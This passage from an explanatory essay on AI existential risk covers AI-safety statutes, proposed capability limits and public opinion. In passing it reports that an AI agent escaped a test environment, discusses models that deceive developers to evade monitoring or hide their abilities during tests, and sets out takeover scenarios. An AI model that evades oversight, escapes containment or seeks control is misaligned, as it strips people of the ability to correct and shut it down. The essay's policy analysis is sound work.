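| Pro-extinctionist | Usually terrible while it happens, but with a better world afterwards | Good, if nobody suffers |

Not all further-loss theorists rely on counting future people. Some think extinction would be bad because it would end art, science and friendship, or leave unfinished the projects that earlier generations began. Others point out that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Someone who holds one of these views can agree with Parfit that the last 1% matters most without multiplying by 10¹⁶. Thorstad's argument also has less force against these reasons, though a tradition that will last only another 500 years is presumably worth less than one that will last a million.

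Torres largely accepts an equivalence view and still thinks people have very strong reasons to prevent extinction, because the deaths of more than 8 billion people would be a horror nobody can properly imagine. Torres adds that the last generation might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not. Survivors of a war can take comfort in knowing that life will go on somewhere, but people who knew that everyone was about to die could not.

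Most pro-extinctionists would also try to prevent a violent takeover. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes it would be better if people stopped having children, opposes killing people to bring about extinction. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for someone to wipe out humanity with engineered diseases.

An equivalence theorist can therefore accept the 3.3-trillion-dollar calculation, since it counts only the deaths of people already alive. A further-loss theorist would pay more, and how much more depends on what else they value and how long they expect humanity to last. The equivalence view is about extinction, so it doesn't apply to a takeover that leaves people alive and comfortable but without any say in their future. Its supporters would have to decide separately how much that loss of control harms people.

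## Choosing safeguards and writing them into rules

A government that decides to pay for protection against AI must write rules that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Lawmakers have defined the gravest risks from AI largely by harm, because inspectors can check a death toll but not a loss of humanity's potential. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of rule that would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

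### What existing rules cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than 1 billion dollars in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

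- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The 50-person figure determines which risks companies must assess, not how much harm they may cause. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. But they set their own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could comply just by following it.

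New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the term and threshold with California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York and California laws now differ mainly in who enforces them. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new enforcement office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

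The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a death toll. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products and companies that depend on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Companies can sign a Code of Practice from July 2025 to help show that they comply. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

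AI companies also have their own frameworks. The table uses versions from 2025, and companies revise these documents often, so anyone relying on a threshold should check the current text.

| Document | Term | Threshold | Single incident required? | Main routes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses | Yes | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes; evading control |
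| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Systemic risk | Significant impact, with no number | No | The Code's four risks, and any others the company identifies |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
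| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Capability threshold | Set by ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | No | Weapons; automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Critical capability level | Abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, with no number | No | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |

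None of these documents uses extinction or humanity's potential as its threshold. OpenAI's framework comes closest to permanence, because OpenAI decides which dangers to track partly by checking whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that it would happen at once or that nobody could feasibly repair it. But the danger must also be measurable, which would make the slow handover hard to include.

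### The three cases under California's law

| Part of the definition | Pandemic | Takeover | Slow handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | True of some models at most |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses | Yes | Yes, if people die; otherwise perhaps through lost property | No |
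| A single incident | Yes, the release of the disease | Probably | No |
| Conduct on the list | Expert-level help with a biological weapon | Evading control | None |
| Exclusions | Possibly, if similar information was public | None obvious | Lawful activity of the federal government |
| Result | Covered, if the model is large enough | Usually covered, if the model is large enough | Not covered |

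The pandemic case is close to what the drafters had in mind. The law excludes information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so the company's best defence would be that its model only repeated such information. That would be hard to maintain if the model had corrected the group's laboratory mistakes.

The training requirement leaves a more serious gap. SB 53 applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some of the most capable, were below that level. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that many were far below it. The statute also counts the calculations used for later fine-tuning and other changes to a model, so some of these models could still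 exceed the threshold. If a model that stayed below it helped start a pandemic, then regardless of the death toll, the pandemic would fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk.

Researchers had anticipated this problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming that more capable models would need ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* similarly describes computing power as measuring less and less of what makes a model capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. The EU presumes that a model is covered at a tenth of California's compute threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

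In the takeover case, SB 53 clearly applies if most people die. If the AI system killed nobody and kept everyone comfortable, the law would probably still apply, because the system would have seized factories and power stations worth far more than a billion dollars, but the permanent end of human control would then count legally as a very large loss of property.

SB 53 is more useful before the takeover. A company must tell the state within 15 days if it discovers that a model has deceived it to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it need not have hurt anyone. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the same provision from New York's law. SB 53 also covers models that a company keeps for its own use, and large developers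 must send the state summaries of their assessments of these models, normally every three months. That matters here because the system that takes over is running its maker's own research and industrial operations.

These duties depend on the company noticing and reporting the deception. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, and nobody could collect it after a successful takeover.

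The slow handover fails nearly every part of the definition because it involves no deaths, no single incident and no conduct on the list. The final exclusion, which covers lawful activity by the federal government, would remove the most important part of the case in America. If Congress passed a law that permanently handed the tax system to AI, no company would have to mention it in a risk assessment.

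### The three cases under the EU definition

The EU definition easily covers the pandemic, as a foreseeable threat to public health from a model that can help make biological weapons. It also covers the takeover, with or without deaths, because people would have lost the ability to direct the system or shut it down. It describes that loss more accurately than California's definition, which includes a bloodless takeover only if property is stolen.

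A lawyer could argue that the slow handover is also a systemic risk, because it affects society as a whole and spreads through the many organisations that depend on AI. The definition does not require a single incident, and the Act's introductory text mentions harm to democratic processes.

But someone would have to show that the effects were negative while most people were pleased with them. The risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a ministry may not need an especially advanced model to process benefit claims. The Code's description of loss of control does not fit well either. Each system has a working off switch, but people can't use it because they no longer know how to manage without the system.

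Even if a court accepted the argument, the duty would fall on the wrong people, because the Act requires each company to assess its own models. If twenty companies supplied the systems that ran a country, each could honestly report that withdrawing its own product would cause only a few weeks of disruption, since customers could switch to a competitor. None would be responsible for finding out whether the country could manage without all twenty.

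### Why lawmakers count deaths

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 puts those recommendations into law. Some industry groups, including TechNet, still opposed it unless legislators changed it, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly.

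Legislators had the larger dangers in mind, and the bill's opening findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. But a company's lawyers need to know in advance whether a duty applies, and a judge needs to be able to decide afterwards whether the company met it. The statute directs officials who review its definitions to consider how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify them. The threshold of "more than 50 people" meets both tests. A duty to protect humanity's potential would leave a judge to settle disputes about value and permanence that divide philosophers. Legislators could agree that 51 deaths would be a disaster without first resolving those disputes.

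A low threshold is also practical. A model that could help kill everyone could almost certainly help kill 51 people, so the law applies long before anyone has to prove that extinction is possible. If the threshold were a tenth of humanity, companies could avoid assessing a model until someone showed that it could kill 800 million people, even though that threshold would sound closer to the existential concern.

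A drawback of the law is that it gives a company the same duty to assess a risk to 60 people as a risk to 8 billion. The company could spend nearly all its effort on the first because it is easier to study. The word "material" may make this worse. Most people would call a one in ten chance of killing 60 people material, though it amounts to six expected deaths. A company could argue that a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone is too small to be material, even though it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

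The definition does not cover recovery either. A company does not have to report whether people could undo the harm, or whether it could still withdraw a model once thousands of businesses relied on it. Lawmakers could fix this without mentioning humanity's potential. They could require each assessment to include the largest plausible harm as well as the most likely one, and to describe how people would regain control if the company's safeguards failed.

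### A limit on how capable AI may become

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, start from the existential concern and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Their two principles, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

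Their reasoning applies even to a system with good values. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that a perfectly aligned AI far beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". This concern differs from California's, since such a system might never hurt anybody.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one process, learning to predict a very large body of data.

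To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would bar companies from training a model that scored *below* an agreed number.

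Basing a rule on the loss has advantages. Companies already calculate it, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. The loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

But perplexity has no natural connection to human ability. Language models became better than people at predicting the next token long before anyone thought they were beyond human control, so a perplexity score can't show how far a model exceeds people at science, persuasion or strategy. Someone would have to work out which scores corresponded to which abilities. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin points out that they don't propose a number, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

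### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems or writing code. This can make the model much more capable while hardly changing the loss.

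For example, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

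If companies had agreed not to go below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), pretraining scores on OpenAI's graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

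Kaplan also thinks a developer could cheat at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

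Finally, a limit could make AI less safe by encouraging companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements and had acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. It is more useful to ask how much protection an imperfect limit would give. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models anyone can download, when compared at the same perplexity, improved about 52% as fast as the best available models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that applied to the leading companies, abilities that would otherwise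 arrive in two years would take nearly four. Ivanov stresses that it may not apply, especially if companies put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't restrict.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would be worth adopting, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Besides cheating, they worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. AI could then improve very suddenly if governments later lifted the limit or one company broke it. They still think a delay would help unless the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good.

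Kaplan would track three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal adds that independent auditors should work inside the companies, because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Kaplan's measures track the danger more directly, but a model that could evade monitoring might also be able to hide this ability during a test. Using both kinds of measure would help, because a model would have little opportunity to disguise how well it predicted text during pretraining.

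Even a perfect limit on superintelligence would leave much of the danger. The pandemic case requires a model with expert knowledge of biology, which is well below superintelligence. The slow handover requires systems that decide faster than people and usually better, which in many office jobs doesn't take superintelligence either. Altman and Brockman's proposal is designed for the takeover case, which shows that a rule motivated by existential concern may not cover every existential catastrophe.

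### Resilience or limits

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a very different policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They would therefore concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

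They use phishing to show why they don't rely on controlling the models. A criminal who wants help with a fraudulent email can ask for a polite message about an unpaid invoice. The request doesn't show its purpose, so the model can't reliably refuse. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud because they can detect a suspicious link or sender. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find weaknesses in software before criminals do.

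They think trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations could make the world more fragile. The restrictions would become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. If the restrictions worked, many people would depend on a few models with the same weaknesses, and fewer defenders would have access to good models. Enforcement might also require the kind of exceptional powers that worry Cremer and Kemp.

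Supporters of limits can reply that resilience works best when people get another chance. A bank can recover from a fraud and improve its filters, but nobody could learn from the mistake after a successful takeover. Resilience also takes time. A government may need years to improve hospital ventilation or replace old software, while Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends heavily on slow adoption by ordinary organisations, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, and a takeover could begin there.

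The strongest counterargument is that a limit protects people only while everyone obeys it. A limit on most of the leading companies could hold them back while a company outside it caught up, and a government that relied on the limit might neglect its defences. An international agreement would reduce this danger, but inspectors would need access to training data and computer code that countries regard as military and commercial secrets. A policy of resilience needs no such agreement, since a country's stockpile of protective masks works whether or not others cooperate.

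Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that it described the resulting competitive disadvantage as real. The disadvantage of pausing alone supports the case for shared limits, because a company that expects its rivals to continue has a strong reason to keep its own pauses short.

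Resilience is clearly the better investment for the pandemic case, but it is a poor substitute for prevention in the takeover case, where the AI system could look for whatever the defenders had missed. Some limit on capability makes more sense against a takeover, at least until developers can show that their monitoring works. Someone who thinks a takeover is extremely unlikely can reasonably object that such a limit gives up too much, so the choice depends heavily on the estimated probability of a takeover.

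### Safeguards that both sides can support

The two approaches are less opposed in practice than they sound. In *Our principles*, published seven months before the proposal for limits, Altman (2026) calls for defences that work against any new pathogen and for using AI to secure critical infrastructure. In the same document, he anticipates periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

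Independent evaluators inside AI companies are another example. Kaplan wants them to verify his measures, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes evaluators with the same access as employees among his principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Someone who rejects talk of extinction could support these evaluators as a way to catch faulty products and false claims, while someone worried about a takeover would want them inside the company because the dangerous system might never be released. Both could also have their own reasons to support reporting deceptive behaviour, protecting whistleblowers and preventing the theft of models.

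For the slow handover, lawmakers would need to regulate the organisations that use AI as well as the companies that make it. A law could require any public body that relies on AI for decisions about more than 100,000 people to handle a random 1% of its cases each year without AI. The body would also have to publish an estimate of how long it would take to resume all the work without AI, and an inspector would test that estimate with an unannounced exercise every few years. Some exercises would have to assume that every AI supplier had failed at once, to cover cases where a whole country depends on several suppliers.

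Narayanan and Kapoor could support this as ordinary preparation for a power cut or a cyberattack. Someone concerned about permanent disempowerment would have a further reason to support it, and might insist on keeping the exercises even if the AI systems had not failed for thirty years. The exercises would cost money, and the staff would be slower and make more mistakes than the software. But an inspector who saw a ministry's recovery time growing could order it to train more people while it still employed somebody who could teach them.

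## Explaining the risk to the public

Rules like these need public support, but most voters will know the assessments behind them only from a summary or a headline. Whoever writes it has to decide whether to speak of extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. Experiments and polls give some idea of how people react to each.

### Do people see extinction as uniquely bad?

Parfit guessed that most people would see the deaths of the last 1% of humanity as a smaller loss than the deaths of the first 99%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of his question on 1,251 people in Britain. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible.

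Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked this group which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, or the one between 80% and 100% dying. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Only 23% chose it, so Parfit had guessed correctly that most people would not.

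Other participants saw altered versions, and the researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
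| Humanity has a long and wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the figure, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. When fewer people die in the story, participants seem to pay more attention to what ends with the last of them. The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people who give Parfit's "wrong" answer have probably just not thought about the long term. (It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.)

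The largest effect came from promising a future without war, crime or depression, which an assessor can't honestly do. In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better thought extinction was worse. In a summary, an assessor can fairly say that extinction would be permanent, but not that humanity would otherwise reach a utopia.

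Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the plain version as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. People who share this view write many of the assessments, and they may not realise how little of their concern the word "extinction" conveys to everyone else.

### How highly people rank preventing it

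People can think extinction would be terrible without wanting governments to make preventing it their first priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In one study, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that governments and society should put preventing extinction above everything else.

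In another study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue, so some people probably ranked it near the top and others near the bottom.

Different people answered the two questions, but the wording is the most likely reason for the gap. People can easily call something the highest priority when the question doesn't mention what it would displace.

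Participants ranked extinction low even though their median estimate of its probability over the next century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. The median American thought the probability would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgements in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, some participants began by considering a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they would require from 20% to 9.5%. But it hardly changed their answers when they chose between spending on preventing extinction and on issues such as healthcare. On a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction, the average was 0.64 with the city example and 0.54 without it, a difference that could easily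 be due to chance.

In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants took a short course on expected value, which explained that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it is large enough. The course lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, but did not make them give extinction a higher priority. An assessor therefore can't count on expected-value calculations in a summary to change readers' priorities.

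In these studies, Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one of several examples. They say researchers still need to test whether naming a single cause changes the answers. They ran the studies between 2022 and early 2024, well before the warnings of September 2026.

### What polls find when the wording changes

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, less than a week after those warnings began. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline goes too far, because there is a majority only if it includes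 the people who answered "moderate", and some of them may have had a 1% chance in mind while others had 40%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So the pandemic case is closer than the takeover case to what most of the public fears.

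People also distinguish between losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans, in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought humans were likely to become unable to control it. At least one respondent in ten therefore thought loss of control likely without thinking destruction likely.

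A survey question that combines extinction and disempowerment doesn't show which outcome respondents expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted a combined question of this kind, which Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. Before the event, the Harvard audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly.

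The format of a survey question also affects how worried people appear to be. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a 2023 poll in which people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 17% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. When Rethink Priorities had asked people directly for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could use the first result to argue that people aren't worried about AI, or the second to argue that they are.

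Comparing answers over time avoids some of these problems. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives may now react more differently to a summary that opens with the end of humanity than they would have in 2023.

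About eight in ten American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The phrase "human control" is popular partly because it is vague. It could refer to an off switch, a ban on autonomous weapons or a minister's ability to take decisions back from software.

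*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though many people choose a neutral answer when pollsters offer one. It is sensible to read the polls on extinction in a similar way, as evidence that many Americans are worried but that the percentage depends heavily on the question.

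These polls differ in their dates, samples and answer options, so they can't isolate the effect of a word, but an experiment could. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested briefing packets that varied in how human-like they made AI sound, and asked people about topics including the loss of human control. Researchers could use the same design to randomly assign readers an "extinction", "catastrophe" or "loss of control" version of one warning, and then ask all of them which safeguards they would support.

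### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think assessors should not talk to the public about extinction, because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also describes AI's role in choosing targets in Iran and Gaza, and students who let it think for them. He accepts that superintelligence is worth worrying about, but argues that flawed AI is already dangerous.

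Politicians and scientific journals have made similar complaints. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

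*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction in 2024 among 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

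The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms, such as bias, false information and lost jobs, also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

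One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such difference. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about present harms, at least immediately afterwards.

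The experiments do not show what months of coverage would do. They also can't test the more serious form of the objection, which concerns how legislators and funders divide their time and money, because Hoes and Gilardi measured only readers' concern. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee with time for ten hearings a year has to drop one to add another on superintelligence, and a charity that gives a grant for one risk has less money for others.

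Researchers could count hearings, bills and grants before and after September 2026, but they would struggle to separate the effect of the extinction warnings from that of other news, including reports of AI agents breaking into computer systems. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the American senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". Such tests might catch a chatbot that invents a ship's cargo as well as one that plans a takeover. But if legislators required tests only for superintelligence, the tests would not help the people Marcetic has in mind.

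Defenders of talking about extinction can also argue that a danger doesn't have to be present, or even likely, to deserve attention if it is bad enough. *Big bang, low bar* makes this point against the *Nature* editorial on existential risk from AI. The two kinds of danger also overlap more than Marcetic's argument suggests. He points out himself that a war between the United States and China could become nuclear and threaten the species. His example would fit easily into Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, and under either description the remedy is for someone to check the report before the planes take off.

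### Is the warning a sales pitch?

The other objection is that a warning of extinction advertises the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors have to persuade them that AI is very powerful, and a technology that could kill everyone sounds very powerful. Customers may also conclude that it can handle everyday tasks such as email. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real and that the people who warn of them may not intend to sell anything.

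The suspicion of salesmanship is understandable because OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, finds it strange for a company to do this while warning that it might destroy humankind. But a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of salesmanship, since American companies that sell shares must disclose material risks to investors.

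In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is more concerned about who gets to define the problem. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore repeat their warnings without asking how these men know. If politicians do the same, large companies may end up helping to write their own rules. For instance, they could support licensing requirements that they can afford but a small competitor can't.

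There are good replies to parts of the claim that these warnings are marketing. Coxon denied that his was a stunt, and he had resigned before he gave it. Ball notes that Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Bostrom was writing about extinction by superintelligence in 2002, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots. Warnings can also be bad for business. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

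A motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Locksmiths profit from fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* shows that someone can take the warnings seriously and reach a conclusion, stated in the title, that would badly hurt sales.

In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26% considered it marketing. An experiment could test part of the objection by offering people the same AI product with and without a warning from its maker, and measuring how much they would pay. It could show whether such warnings increase sales, but not why an executive gave one. Lobbying records would be a better source for the claim about regulation, since they might show whether companies privately ask legislators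 for the same rules they call for in public.

An assessor can't remove these suspicions, but can avoid adding to them. If an estimate comes from someone who works for an AI company, the assessor should disclose that in the summary and include any evidence that doesn't depend on that person's authority, such as an independent test.

### Writing the summary

Here is the kind of sentence that often appears at the top of an assessment:

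> Experts warn that AI poses a serious existential risk that could have catastrophic consequences for humanity within years, and urgent action is needed.

A reader can't tell whether people die, how many experts agree, how likely the outcome is or who should do what. With invented figures, an assessor writing about the takeover case could replace it with this:

> Our panel's median estimates are a 1% chance that an AI system kills everyone by the end of 2045, and a 3% chance that people survive but permanently lose the power to overrule AI systems. These are personal judgements, and members disagreed widely. We ask the committee to decide by March whether to spend $40 million a year from the existing computer security budget on independent tests of unreleased AI models.

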